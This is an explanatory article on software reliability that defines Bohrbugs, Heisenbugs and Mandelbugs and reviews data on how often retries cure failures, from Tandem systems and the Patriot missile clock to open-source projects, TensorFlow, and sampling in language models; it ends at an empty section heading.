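# Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs as a classification for failures of learned components

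## What did Jim Gray mean by Bohrbugs and Heisenbugs?

Bohrbug and Heisenbug are engineers' names for two kinds of software fault. A Bohrbug makes a program fail every time someone repeats the same conditions, while a Heisenbug makes it fail once but usually not when someone repeats the operation. The names refer to the physicists Niels Bohr, whose model of the atom is simple and solid, and Werner Heisenberg, whose uncertainty principle concerns the limits of measurement. Jim Gray worked for Tandem Computers, which made machines that keep running when parts of them break. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) argued that most of the faults left in mature software are Heisenbugs, so a system can survive them by trying the operation again.

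The distinction matters for estimating how often a system will fail, because a second attempt or a second copy of the program helps a lot against a Heisenbug but not at all against a Bohrbug. The same question arises with language models, which choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a bad answer now may get a good one a moment later. That looks like a Heisenbug, but how similar it is depends on what Gray's terms mean and which mechanism his argument relied on.

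### The basic terms

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to record a minimum consensus on vocabulary among engineers who study failing systems. Their first three terms form a chain of cause and effect. For example, a bank might pay a higher rate on savings accounts with a balance of 1,000 or more.

- A fault is the defect: the programmer wrote "greater than 1,000" where the rule requires "1,000 or more".
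- An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces: for a customer with exactly 1,000, the program's memory now holds the lower rate.
- A failure is the wrong behaviour that someone outside can see: the customer's statement shows too little interest.
- A retry is another attempt at the same operation after a failure: a cash machine that gets no answer from the bank sends the request again.
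- A replica is a further copy of a component that can do the same work: a second disc holds the same accounts.
- The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a component fails when something calls on it: a shutdown valve that sticks on one call in a thousand has a probability of 0.001.

A fault causes no error until some input activates it, so the bank's fault stays dormant for every customer whose balance is not exactly 1,000. Many errors also never become failures, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it.

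It is not obvious how a program can have a probability of failure on demand. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment that runs on electronics, sorts safety functions that seldom have to act into four levels. The weakest level tolerates up to one dangerous failure in ten demands. The strictest requires fewer than one in 10,000, and nobody may claim better than one in 100,000. Yet the standard also classes every software failure as systematic, unlike the random failures of hardware. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics behind the standard, reconciles the two by treating software as always failing on the same inputs, while the inputs arrive unpredictably. On that view, the probability of failure on demand is the share of demands whose inputs make the software fail.

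(The chapter also warns that the standard's own measure, an average over time, counts how long a function is unavailable. A program that is always available and sometimes wrong scores zero on that measure, so the chance of an unsuccessful result per call is the more useful quantity for software.)

If software always behaved in this way, a retry would be pointless. Gray's argument begins by denying that it does.

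### Why a second copy looks useless against a design fault

Copies protect against hardware failure because two discs seldom wear out on the same day. If each disc fails once in M hours on average and replacing it takes R hours, the pair loses data only when the surviving disc fails during the replacement. This happens on average once in M²/(2R) hours, provided the two discs fail independently. With M at 10,000 and R at 24, that is about two million hours, or 240 years. Gray assumed discs rated above 10,000 hours and put the figure at over 1,000 years. In the failure reports Tandem collected, the figure was more than 5 million hours, or roughly 570 years, which is close enough to the calculations for practical purposes.

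Gray added that two copies of a module are enough only if each one either works properly or stops, and if its failure doesn't spread beyond it. The mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that a machine built from unreliable parts needed a redundancy of 20,000 to run for 100 years between failures, whereas Tandem managed with two. Gray attributed the difference to von Neumann's design having no modules, so that a failure in any bundle of wires brought down the whole machine.

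Software does not wear out, but a copy of a program contains every design fault in the original. Avižienis and colleagues write that identical channels suit physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently, while design faults that appear reproducibly call for channels with separate designs. Separate designs are expensive because somebody has to write the program twice.

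By 1985 software was Tandem's main technical problem. Gray analysed the failures that customers reported over seven months from more than 2,000 systems, covering over 1,300 system-years of operation. After he removed the early failures of new products and the failures of unduplicated discs, 107 remained. Administration (operators, configuration, maintenance) caused 42 per cent of them, software 25 per cent and hardware 18 per cent. These shares are rough, because Gray thought the reports covered about half of all failures and suspected that operators were slow to report their own mistakes. But one would expect software to cause more failures than hardware in machines whose hardware was duplicated.

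Tandem supplied about 4 million lines of code, and Gray guessed that one bug per thousand lines survived testing, which makes several thousand bugs. Yet software brought a given system down only about once in 50 years, even though both halves of each pair ran the same programs. That rate would be hard to explain if a copy were useless against a design fault.

### Gray's hypothesis

Gray started from hardware, where most faults are transient. A memory bit flips or a message arrives garbled, and the next attempt works. Engineers already exploited this with error-correcting memory and retransmission, which by various estimates multiplied the time between hardware failures by 5 to 100. Gray conjectured that software behaves similarly, so that if the system resets the program's state and retries a failed operation, the operation will usually succeed.

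The reason is that testing removes the faults that are easy to reproduce. Commercial software goes through design reviews, quality assurance, alpha and beta tests, and then months or years of use. If a fault causes a failure on every repetition, a tester who sees the failure can produce it again, trace it to its cause and fix it. The faults that survive need a rare coincidence to cause a failure. Gray named three sorts: strange hardware conditions, such as a device that briefly malfunctions; limits, such as a full disc or an overflowing counter; and race conditions, where the result depends on which of two activities happens first.

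A race condition shows why the second attempt works. Two processes each add a deposit to an account that holds 100. The first reads 100, but before it writes 110, the second also reads 100 and writes 120. The first then writes 110, and the deposit of 20 is lost. The programmer forgot to make each process lock the account, so the fault is present on every run, but it causes harm only when the two processes interleave in that order, which may happen once in a million runs. Gray's comment on such cases was "After all, it worked a minute ago!" When the system retries the operation, the other process has finished its update, and the deposit goes through.

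The second copy contains the same fault, but a Heisenbug causes a failure only when the circumstances that activate it are also present. The hypothesis can therefore hold even though the copies are identical. It is also compatible with the view of software behind IEC 61508, that the same input produces the same failure, if "input" includes everything that affects the program. That would include the timing of other processes and the free space on the disc, which are not all the same when someone repeats a deposit.

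Gray called it a conjecture that most faults in production software are Heisenbugs, and said that systems programmers already knew this from experience. His one measurement was a log of 132 software faults, only one of which persisted when a second process retried the operation. Nearly twenty years later, Avižienis and colleagues distinguished solid faults, whose activation is reproducible, from elusive ones, whose activation is not. They likewise held that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive. Their paper is a taxonomy and contains no new count. The argument from testing is plausible, but it applies only to software that has been through years of testing and use. It doesn't cover new products, which caused about a third of all the failures in Gray's sample.

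### How a system survives a Heisenbug

To retry a failed operation, a system has to detect the failure, undo the half-finished work, and then have something take over the task. Gray described a mechanism for each step.

A fail-fast process (a process is a running program with its own memory) detects errors by checking its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. It shares no memory with other processes and communicates only by messages, which limits how a wrong value can spread. When it finds an error, it signals failure and stops, because the alternative is to continue with bad data. Bruce Lindsay, a database researcher at IBM, defends the same rule in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Bruce Lindsay*. He argues that if a component cannot do what its caller asked, it should report the failure and not do something else. He adds that detection almost always relies on some redundancy,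 such as a label on each disc block that records where the block belongs, and that consistency checks may take up a tenth of a program's lines.

Gray relied on process pairs for the takeover. A primary process does the work on one processor, and a backup stands ready on another. When the primary stops, its callers' messages go to the backup, which continues within milliseconds or seconds. The designs differ in how much information the backup receives in advance. In one, the primary sends its backup every change of state before each major event, which works very well but makes programs hard to write. In another, the operating system saves all the messages and replays them to the backup, which creates heavy message traffic. In a third, the primary sends only a logical description of each update. Gray noted that this design also makes a bug in the primary less likely to corrupt the backup, because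 the backup does not copy the primary's memory directly.

In the simplest kind of process pair, which Gray called persistent, the backup starts with no state except a record of which sessions were open. This design is easy to program and adds little overhead, but a failure can leave work half done. If the primary stops partway through a transfer, the money may have left one account without reaching the other, and a naive retry would withdraw it twice.

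A transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or all leave no trace. The system logs each change so that it can undo a transaction that does not finish. When a persistent process fails, the system aborts its unfinished transactions, which returns the database to its state before they began, and restarts them from the original request. Gray recommended combining persistent processes with transactions because application programmers could then write ordinary code in Cobol or Fortran and still get the protection. Only the people who wrote the operating system's core, the transaction mechanism and some device drivers still had to build their process pairs by hand.

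Gray's discussion of lockstep shows most clearly what he thought the backup was for. In a lockstep pair, two processors execute the same instructions at the same moment. If one breaks, the other carries on, so lockstep protects well against hardware faults. Gray wrote that it gives no protection against Heisenbugs, because both processors hit any programming bug together and fail in exactly the same way. They share the timing and the state as well as the program, so whatever coincidence activates the fault on one activates it on the other.

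The same race condition is therefore survivable in a system with checkpoints and fatal in one with lockstep, though both run two copies. A pair protects against a software fault only to the extent that the second execution differs from the first, so a designer who makes the copies more alike, perhaps for good hardware reasons, gives up that protection.

### Two meanings of one word

The word Heisenbug came from Bruce Lindsay, not Gray. In *Bruce Lindsay Speaks Out* (Winslett, 2005), Lindsay says he coined it on a drunken night in Berkeley, when he and Gray were working on an operating system named CAL-TSS and had a bug that vanished whenever they turned on a measurement. He had been reading some physics, and the bug reminded him of how measuring a thing disturbs it. In his conversation with ACM Queue, he insists that the real definition of a Heisenbug is a problem that goes away when someone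 looks for its cause, by switching on tracing or adding a parameter. He says the usual reasons are several activities running at once or the way the program's data happened to fall in memory.

Lindsay used "Heisenbug" for a fault that changes when someone probes it, while Gray used it for a fault whose failure goes away on a retry. Gray's report mixes the two meanings. It describes Heisenbugs as bugs that go away when you look at them, and a few lines later counts a fault as a Heisenbug because a second process succeeded where the first had failed. This matters little for race conditions, because tracing and retrying both change the timing.

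In other cases, a failure is a Heisenbug by only one of the two definitions. Suppose a program crashes on every run because it reads a memory cell that it never set and its data always lie in the same places. A programmer adds a few lines of tracing, the data shift, and the crash disappears. This is a Heisenbug by Lindsay's definition but a Bohrbug by Gray's test, because the unmodified program would crash again on a retry. A failure caused by a full disc can be a Heisenbug by Gray's test but not by Lindsay's definition, because it may well be gone in an hour when someone has deleted some files, but tracing will not make it go away.

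Later usage has stretched the word further. Walker (2016), in *Heisenbug*, describes a Univac computer that began to crash in 1974 after he wrote a program to show the machine's idle time as moving lights on the maintenance panel. Other sites ran the same program without trouble. To watch the lights, an operator had to turn a knob that connected the panel to an internal register. At Walker's site, that register contained a weak component that failed at random under the extra electrical load. Observing the machine caused the failure, and the fault was in the hardware. Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi, who later revised the classification, kept Lindsay's meaning for Heisenbug and used the broader term Mandelbug for faults whose failures merely look random.

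For questions about retries, Gray's sense is the relevant one. Lindsay's becomes relevant when the worry is that a system behaves differently under test.

### Random draws and credit

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine then samples, or randomly draws, one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text. A single unlucky token early on can therefore change everything that follows.

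The operator sets the temperature, T, which controls how spread out the probabilities are. The routine gives a token with score s a weight of exp(s/T), and the token's probability is its share of the total weight. If three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent at a temperature of 1, about 87, 12 and 2 per cent at 0.5, and about 51, 31 and 19 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 100 per cent. The "random" draws come from a formula that generates a long series of numbers from a starting number, the seed. The same seed gives the same draws, and so the same text, as long as the model, the input and the arithmetic are also the same. A different seed gives different draws, which can produce different text.

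Let p(x) be the probability that an independent attempt on input x fails. For the bank's interest program, p(x) is 1 for a balance of exactly 1,000 and 0 for every other balance. For a language model that samples its tokens, p(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

These values affect what engineers call credit. A risk model combines the failure probabilities of a system's parts into an estimate of how often the whole will fail, and credit is the reduction in that estimate allowed for a safeguard. Suppose one attempt at a task fails once in 100 demands. If a second attempt fails independently of the first, and some check reliably notices the first failure, both fail once in 10,000 demands, and the modeller may give the retry credit for a factor of 100. If all the failures come from inputs where p(x) is 1, the second attempt fails whenever the first does, and the retry should get no credit.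 A single attempt has the same average failure rate in both cases, so the modeller cannot choose the factor from that rate alone.

Avižienis and colleagues say a safeguard lacks "failure independence coverage" when failures assumed to be independent have a shared cause. Gray ran into the same limit in practice. He saw no point in giving Tandem's systems a third process, because operators and other parts of the system failed so much more often than a pair of processes did that a third would have made no measurable difference.

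## What did Grottke and Trivedi add with the Mandelbug?

Gray counted a fault as a Heisenbug if a second attempt got past it. That test works after the event, but it doesn't explain why the second attempt succeeded. Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi, reliability researchers who worked together at Duke University, came to that question through "software aging", the tendency of long-running programs to slow down and crash more often although nobody has changed their code. To explain it, they began by clarifying the kinds of bug and how they relate to one another in *Software faults, software aging and software rejuvenation* (2005).

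Their scheme has two main classes. Trivedi, Grottke and Andrade (2010), in *Software fault mitigation and availability assurance techniques*, restate the definitions from the papers of 2005 and 2007:

- A Bohrbug is a fault that engineers can in principle isolate easily, and that causes failure consistently under a well-defined set of conditions.
- A Mandelbug is a fault whose behaviour appears chaotic or even non-deterministic, because its activation or the propagation of its errors is complex.

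Activation is the moment when the fault produces its first error. Propagation is the chain by which that error leads to further errors and finally to a failure.

Bohrbug and Mandelbug both began as programmers' slang, and Mandelbug alludes to Benoît Mandelbrot, who studied fractals. Word Spy, an online dictionary, quotes a 1990 entry in which a Bohrbug's conditions are "possibly unknown but well-defined", so a fault can go unexplained for years and still be a Bohrbug. In a 1997 paper that the dictionary also quotes, Yi-Min Wang and colleagues blamed rarely triggered Bohrbugs for many network failures that led to extensive outages.

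### A long delay between activation and failure

Suppose a clerk at the bank corrects the spelling of a customer's name on 3 March, and a fault in the correction routine also sets that customer's interest rate to zero. Every night the interest program reads the zero and adds nothing to the month's total. On 10 March a weekly job reloads all the rates from a master list, so the rate is right again. On 31 March the customer receives a statement that is missing a week's interest.

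A programmer who investigates will find that the rate, the interest program and the statement program are all correct. If she opens a test account and repeats what happened on 31 March, the statement comes out right. The step that activated the fault happened four weeks earlier and seems to have nothing to do with interest. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in a program that passes through six states. One wrong variable corrupts another, and the program overwrites the first before any failure shows, leaving no trace of where the trouble began.

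The failure in this example is not random. Repeating everything that happened in March would produce the same wrong statement, so the failure looks erratic only to people who see just the end of the sequence. Retrying by printing the statement again doesn't help, because the month's total is still wrong. The bank would have to recalculate the month's interest with the correct rate. A retry therefore doesn't cure every Mandelbug.

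### Dependence on the system-internal environment

A fault is also a Mandelbug if its activation depends on the "system-internal environment". Grottke and Trivedi use this term for everything in the computer system that surrounds an application, such as the operating system, other programs and hardware.

The lost deposit from Gray's argument shows how. Suppose the gap between reading the balance and writing the new one is five millionths of a second, and two deposits reach the account at random moments within the same second. The chance that they collide is about twice the gap divided by one second, or one in 100,000. If the operating system suspends whichever process is ahead between its read and its write, and runs another program for a hundredth of a second, the gap becomes about 2,000 times longer and the chance of a collision rises to about 2 per cent.

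The deposits and the bank's code are the same in both cases. The results differ because an unrelated program was competing for the processor, and the tester has no record of that. A retry usually works here, as Gray argued.

### Heisenbugs and aging-related bugs

Every software fault is either a Bohrbug or a Mandelbug. Lindsay's Heisenbug, a fault that changes when someone probes it, is a type of Mandelbug because probing acts on the fault through the system-internal environment, for instance by altering the timing.

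The race condition illustrates this too. According to *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook on programs that do several things at once, adding tracing can easily make a bug less likely to appear. The book recommends making the bug more likely instead, for example by adding a delay to the code where the race occurs or by increasing the load. In the bank's case, the programmer could add a delay of a hundredth of a second between the read and the write. This would have the same effect as the operating system's interruption, and the failure would turn up several times in an hour of testing, often enough to study.

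An aging-related bug is another type of Mandelbug, one that can make failures more frequent or performance worse as the system keeps running. Trivedi and colleagues give two ways this can come about:

- Errors can accumulate. A program with a memory leak takes memory for each request and fails to return some of it. If a server has 8,000 megabytes free and loses one megabyte per 100 requests, it runs out after 800,000 requests, though no single request did noticeable harm.
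- The time since the last start can itself affect whether the fault causes an error, without anything piling up in the meantime.

Grottke, Matias and Trivedi (2009), in *The fundamentals of software aging*, later developed this into a taxonomy of aging, illustrated with three case studies. In their scheme, a fault is a Bohrbug, an aging-related bug or a Mandelbug unrelated to aging. A Heisenbug can be either kind of Mandelbug, aging-related or not, since a fault that worsens with running time could in principle also vanish under tracing.

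### Why each class has its own remedy

The remedy for a Bohrbug is to remove it, which is feasible because the failure recurs whenever the same conditions do. If customers find it first, the vendor can reproduce it in the lab and send out a correction. Retrying under the same conditions doesn't help, but changing them slightly can. If a navigation program crashes whenever two sensor readings are exactly equal, it can try again with one reading shifted by a thousandth. Engineers call this data diversity, and it is cheaper than writing a second program to a separate design.

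Testing works less well against Mandelbugs because a test may not include the circumstances that activate them. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, distinguish direct factors from indirect ones and count a bug as a Mandelbug if it involves at least one indirect factor. They conclude that tests which systematically combine factors can still find Mandelbugs with high assurance, provided the indirect factors are present during the test. That condition is hard to meet for a product that will run on thousands of differently loaded machines.

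The alternative is to let the failure happen and recover from it, either by retrying or by switching to a replica. Like Gray's process pairs, both rely on conditions being different the second time. In *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs*, Grottke, Kim and colleagues (2016) therefore treat the difficulty of reproducing these failures, which frustrates testers, as an opportunity for recovery. Nobody knows beforehand how much of the environment has to change, so systems often start with the quickest measure and escalate. They may restart one component, then the application, then switch to another machine, then reboot.

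Suppose restarting an application takes 10 seconds and fixes 80 per cent of failures, while a reboot takes 300 seconds and fixes them all. Trying the restart first takes 10 + 0.2 × 300 = 70 seconds on average, compared with 300 for rebooting immediately. Escalation saves time on average as long as the quick measure takes less time than its chance of success multiplied by the time the slow one takes.

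Operators can guard against an aging-related bug by restarting the system before it fails, which engineers call rejuvenation. This makes sense only if the failure rate rises with running time. Otherwise, a restart causes downtime without reducing failures. Suppose the expected number of failures per hour is 0.001 times the hours since the last start. Over 100 hours, the expected total is 5 failures without a restart, but 0.5 if operators restart the system every 10 hours, because each stretch contributes 0.05. Restarting more often would reduce failures further but increase downtime, so Grottke and Trivedi reviewed methods for finding the best interval. Some use a model of how the system degrades, while others use symptoms such as memory use that keeps climbing.

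### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. After the radar detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of detection to work out where to look next, and ignored everything outside that region, the "range gate". This calculation needed the time in seconds, so the computer multiplied the count by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact representation in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, so the computer's 24-bit registers could hold only an approximation. In *Roundoff Error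 and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Skeel calculates that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore came out short by about 0.000000095 seconds.

After 100 hours the clock had ticked 3.6 million times, and 3.6 million times that amount is 0.34 seconds. GAO's figures show how the error grew:

| Hours since start | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
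|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the last distance would be closer to 575 metres. The conclusion is the same at either speed, because the battery lost its target once the gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far.

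Skeel noticed that the rounding alone couldn't account for this. The computer predicts a missile's position using the time between two radar pulses. If both times are short by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, and the error over one second is a millionth of a second. Skeel traced the problem to changes that programmers had made so that the Patriot could handle fast ballistic missiles. They had written a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they inserted it in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The program was therefore subtracting a slightly short time from an accurate one, and the whole 0.34 seconds remained in the difference. On this account, the fault was the missing calls to the new routine, the error was the wrong elapsed time, and the failure was that the battery never engaged the Scud.

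Rebooting took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. The fault was still in the program, but the conversion error was negligible while the count was small. Rebooting every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20 per cent of the gate, but left the battery unable to respond to an attack for up to four and a half minutes a day. The Army had the information to recommend this. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, which implies 50 per cent after 20 hours if the shift grows in proportion to time. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long, and on 21 February they warned users only about "very long run times", without saying how long that meant. The corrected software arrived at Dhahran the day after the attack.

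Researchers who classify software faults agree that the Patriot fault was aging-related, but they disagree about the kind of aging. Weiss and colleagues describe a rounding error that kept propagating, and they list such errors among the things that accumulate. Trivedi and colleagues cite the incident to illustrate the effect of total running time. Skeel's explanation fits Trivedi's view better, because the clock's count was exact throughout and the computer converted it again each time, so no wrong value was building up in memory for a monitoring program to find.

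The Patriot's fault was a Mandelbug by definition, but it would have behaved like a Bohrbug on a retry. An immediate retry would not have saved the barracks, because the error was virtually the same a second later. A second battery that had been running just as long would not have helped either, only a machine with a different starting time.

### Objections to the definitions

Ram Chillarege (2011) argues in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers and a case study* that people are confused about what Bohrbugs and Mandelbugs are because the definitions don't use triggers. A trigger, a term from an established scheme for classifying defects, is whatever makes a dormant fault produce a failure. Chillarege proposed sorting faults by their triggers and did so for a software product already in use.

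The criticism of the original wording seems right. The wording sets no threshold for "complex", so a fault that appears chaotic to one engineer may look simple to another who knows the system better. A fault can also have both "well-defined conditions" and "complex activation". For example, the conditions for losing a deposit are well-defined (one process reads between the other's read and write), and if a programmer forces that order, the deposit disappears every time.

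Later versions of the definitions partly address this. By 2010 Trivedi and colleagues had specified that the complexity consists either of a time lag, in which the system passes through several errors before it fails, or of indirect factors such as timing and interactions with other applications. This is close to a definition based on triggers, and Kacker and colleagues could apply the indirect-factor criterion without judging how chaotic a failure looked. Chillarege's estimate of the share of Mandelbugs was also close to that of an earlier study of space missions, which is mildly reassuring, although two methods can agree on the share and disagree about individual faults. The time-lag criterion remains vague because nobody has said how long the lag must be.

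Feinbube, Tröger and Polze (2016), in *The landscape of software failure cause models*, go further and separate the conditions that activate a fault from the defect in the code. "Bohrbug" and "Mandelbug" would then describe the activation conditions, so the same faulty line could be a Bohrbug in one system and a Mandelbug in another. They reviewed 156 papers that model the causes of software failure and found that few model these conditions, so there was little work for the classification to build on.

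The other objection is that a fault's class depends on what counts as the program and what counts as its environment. If the order in which the operating system runs the processes is part of the input, the lost deposit is a Bohrbug, because the same input always produces the same failure. The Patriot's fault is also a Bohrbug if the hours since the last start are an input. The program that crashes on every run until someone adds tracing is hard to classify too, because it fails as consistently as a Bohrbug but is a Heisenbug in Lindsay's sense, and those are supposed to be Mandelbugs. Even Feinbube and colleagues are inconsistent, since they state in one place that activation depends only on the system's internal state and in another that it also depends on the environment. How to define a Heisenbug with mathematical precision was still an open question in a scholarship report from netidee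 (2025).

Grottke and Trivedi's definitions count everything outside an application, as well as its running time, as part of the environment. This boundary is a convention, and it moves if the operating system is itself the product under study. To judge how useful a retry would be, it helps more to ask which conditions will differ on the second attempt. An immediate retry changes the order in which processes run but leaves the running time almost the same, whereas a reboot resets both. For a language model, the corresponding question is whether a retry also changes the seed.

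## How often does a retry cure a failure in ordinary software?

Only records of real failures can show how often the conditions that activated a fault have changed by the second attempt. Engineers have collected such records for operating systems, databases, spacecraft and a machine-learning library. Estimates of the share of failures that a retry cures range from about 9 per cent to 99 per cent. Much of the gap arises because some researchers checked whether running systems recovered from failures, while others read bug reports and judged whether a retry would have helped.

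### Systems that tried to recover

Gray found one Bohrbug among 132 faults in the spooler error logs of several dozen Tandem systems. Tandem had built the spooler, the program that queues work for printers, as a set of fail-fast processes. Gray counted a fault as a Bohrbug if the stopped process's partner failed on the same operation, so the retry worked for the other 131 faults, or 99.2 per cent.

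A percentage based on one Bohrbug is imprecise. If the true share of Bohrbugs were 4 per cent, a sample of 132 would contain at most one about 3 per cent of the time, so a share that high can't be ruled out. The difference is large for a risk model, because retries would cut failures by a factor of 132 at the observed share but 25 at a share of 4 per cent.

Gray also cited a study of MVS, IBM's operating system for mainframes. About 90 per cent of the faults in its system software had a recovery routine, code that takes over when the function it guards fails. The routines kept the system running in 76 per cent of these cases, and Gray concluded that they made the time between failures four times as long (1/0.24 is about 4). That is right for the faults that had a routine, but if the other 10 per cent always brought the system down, the overall success rate would be 0.9 × 0.76, or 68 per cent,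 and the factor would be about 3. Gray counted every fault that the system recovered from as a Heisenbug, which may overstate their number, since a recovery routine can do more than repeat the operation.

*Software Dependability in the Tandem GUARDIAN System* (Lee and Iyer, 1995) is the most careful study of actual recoveries. It covers 200 reports from four months of 1991 in which a processor had stopped, apparently because of a fault in Tandem's operating system. Tandem's analysts found a software fault behind 153 of them and suspected one behind another 26. The other 21 were mostly hardware faults or operating mistakes. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, Lee and Iyer had 169 software failures. In 138 of these (82 per cent), only one processor stopped and the rest of the system kept running.

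It is tempting to read 82 per cent as the success rate of a retry, but Lee and Iyer looked into why the system had survived each of the 138 failures, and the reasons vary:

- In 40 cases the backup repeated the failed task, and the fault did not activate again.
- In 28 cases the backup took over but never repeated the task.
- In 22 cases the processor that stopped was running a backup, so there was nothing to take over.
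- In 26 cases nobody had found the fault.
- The remaining 22 were cases that Lee and Iyer could not classify, or in which the error came to light only after the task had finished.

In one of the 40, a retry worked much as Gray described. A process asked for a buffer, a block of memory to hold data, when its processor was so busy that none was free. The routine that hands out buffers wrongly reported success, the process used an address that nobody had set, and the processor stopped. The backup ran on a different processor, which probably had a free buffer.

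The 28 cases are different. An operator ran a monitoring tool with a rarely used option, and the tool overwrote part of the memory map of the processor it was monitoring, which stopped both the processor and the tool. The other programs' backups worked because nobody ran the tool on their processor. If the operator had run it there, that processor might well have stopped too.

The 22 failures of backups resulted from the recovery mechanism itself. Process pairs make the operating system more complicated, and some of the extra code had faults.

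Lee and Iyer lowered their estimate to 78 per cent by leaving out the 28 cases, and to 74 per cent by also leaving out the 22 failures of backups. A stricter calculation compares the 40 successes with the 17 cases in which a second processor stopped because the backup hit the same fault as the primary. On this count, a repeated task succeeded in 40 of 57 cases, or 70 per cent. The 40 proven cures are only 24 per cent of all 169 failures. The 70 per cent figure is the closest to what a modeller wants to know, which is the chance that a second attempt succeeds. It is probably a little low, because it leaves out the unexplained failures, whose faults were presumably hard to activate again.

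Lee and Iyer's survival rate may also be low because many failures went unreported. Experienced Tandem engineers told them that customers did not report about 80 per cent of software failures, and that most of the unreported ones had stopped only one processor. If so, the system survived about 96 per cent of its software failures, which is not far from Gray's figure. Gray's data came from the spooler's log, which recorded errors automatically, whereas a person had to write each report that Lee and Iyer studied.

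### Bug reports read afterwards

Bug reports for open-source software suggest that retries work much less often. By the end of the 1990s, the public archives of the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database described at least 139 distinct faults that could crash the program, hang it, make it return an error or open a security hole. Of these, 113 (81 per cent) did not depend on anything outside the program. One version of Apache, for example, crashed whenever a browser sent it a very long web address. Another 14 depended on a condition that would probably persist, such as a full disc. Only 12 (9 per cent) depended on a condition that would probably be gone by the second attempt, such as a new user logging in at the same moment as an administrator issued a command.

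The proportions differ somewhat by program. Faults that did not depend on the environment made up 72 per cent in Apache and 87 per cent in GNOME, and transient faults ranged from 5 per cent in MySQL to 14 per cent in Apache. All these figures are judgements based on the text of the reports and the source code. Nobody ran the programs to see whether a retry worked, so a fault could be in the wrong class if its report left out some condition in the environment.

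Studies that use Grottke and Trivedi's definitions find more faults that depend on circumstances. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) classified the faults found in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. According to Weiss and colleagues, 61.4 per cent of the 520 faults were Bohrbugs and 36.5 per cent were Mandelbugs. The 4.4 per cent they report as aging-related must be a share of all the faults (23 of 520), although their wording, "of which", presents it as a share of the Mandelbugs. No whole number of the 190 Mandelbugs gives 4.4 per cent, since 8 would be 4.2 per cent and 9 would be 4.7 per cent. About one Mandelbug in eight was therefore aging-related.

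Chillarege sorted faults by their triggers and estimated that roughly 20 to 40 per cent of the faults in one commercial product were Mandelbugs. The share was about the same in every component.

One study covers a deep-learning framework, TensorFlow, a widely used library for building machine-learning models. Du, Xiao and Sui, in *Fault Triggers in the TensorFlow Framework* (2020), examined the 2,285 public reports that developers had labelled as bugs and closed in the project's first four years. Only 953 described an actual bug, and many of the others were feature requests. The 953 included 745 Bohrbugs (78 per cent) and 157 Mandelbugs (16 per cent), and the other 51 gave too little information to classify.

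Of the 157 Mandelbugs, 88 were aging-related, and 74 of those involved badly managed memory. Of the other 69, 32 depended on timing and 22 on the surrounding system. In one timing bug, TensorFlow copied operations in an order that varied between runs, and the user who reported it warned that others might need to run the example several times before it failed.

Du and colleagues note that the share of Mandelbugs was about 36 per cent in the Linux kernel, 31 per cent in Android and 38 per cent in MySQL, roughly twice as high as in TensorFlow. Their explanation is that machine-learning software is hard to test, its developers keep adding functions (and new Bohrbugs with them), and users are less likely to notice Mandelbugs.

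Trivedi, Mansharamani and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery from failures due to Mandelbugs in IT systems*, used more than ten production systems to draw a flowchart of recovery, and Grottke and colleagues developed this approach in their 2016 paper using real cases from eleven systems. Their formulas give the average time to recover, which lets a designer compare strategies and can help an operator choose between a restart and a reboot after a Mandelbug. But because all their cases were Mandelbugs, the formulas can't show what share of failures either action would cure.

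| Software | Unit counted | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem spooler (Gray) | errors that a process detected | 132 | 99% gone on retry |
| Tandem operating system (Lee and Iyer) | reported processor failures | 169 | 82% survived, 24% known cures by retry |
| Apache, GNOME and MySQL | distinct serious faults | 139 | 9% transient |
| On-board software of 18 space missions (Grottke and colleagues) | distinct faults | 520 | 36.5% Mandelbugs |
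| One commercial product (Chillarege) | faults in a product in use | – | about 20–40% Mandelbugs |
| TensorFlow (Du and colleagues) | distinct faults | 953 | 16% Mandelbugs |

### Why the figures disagree

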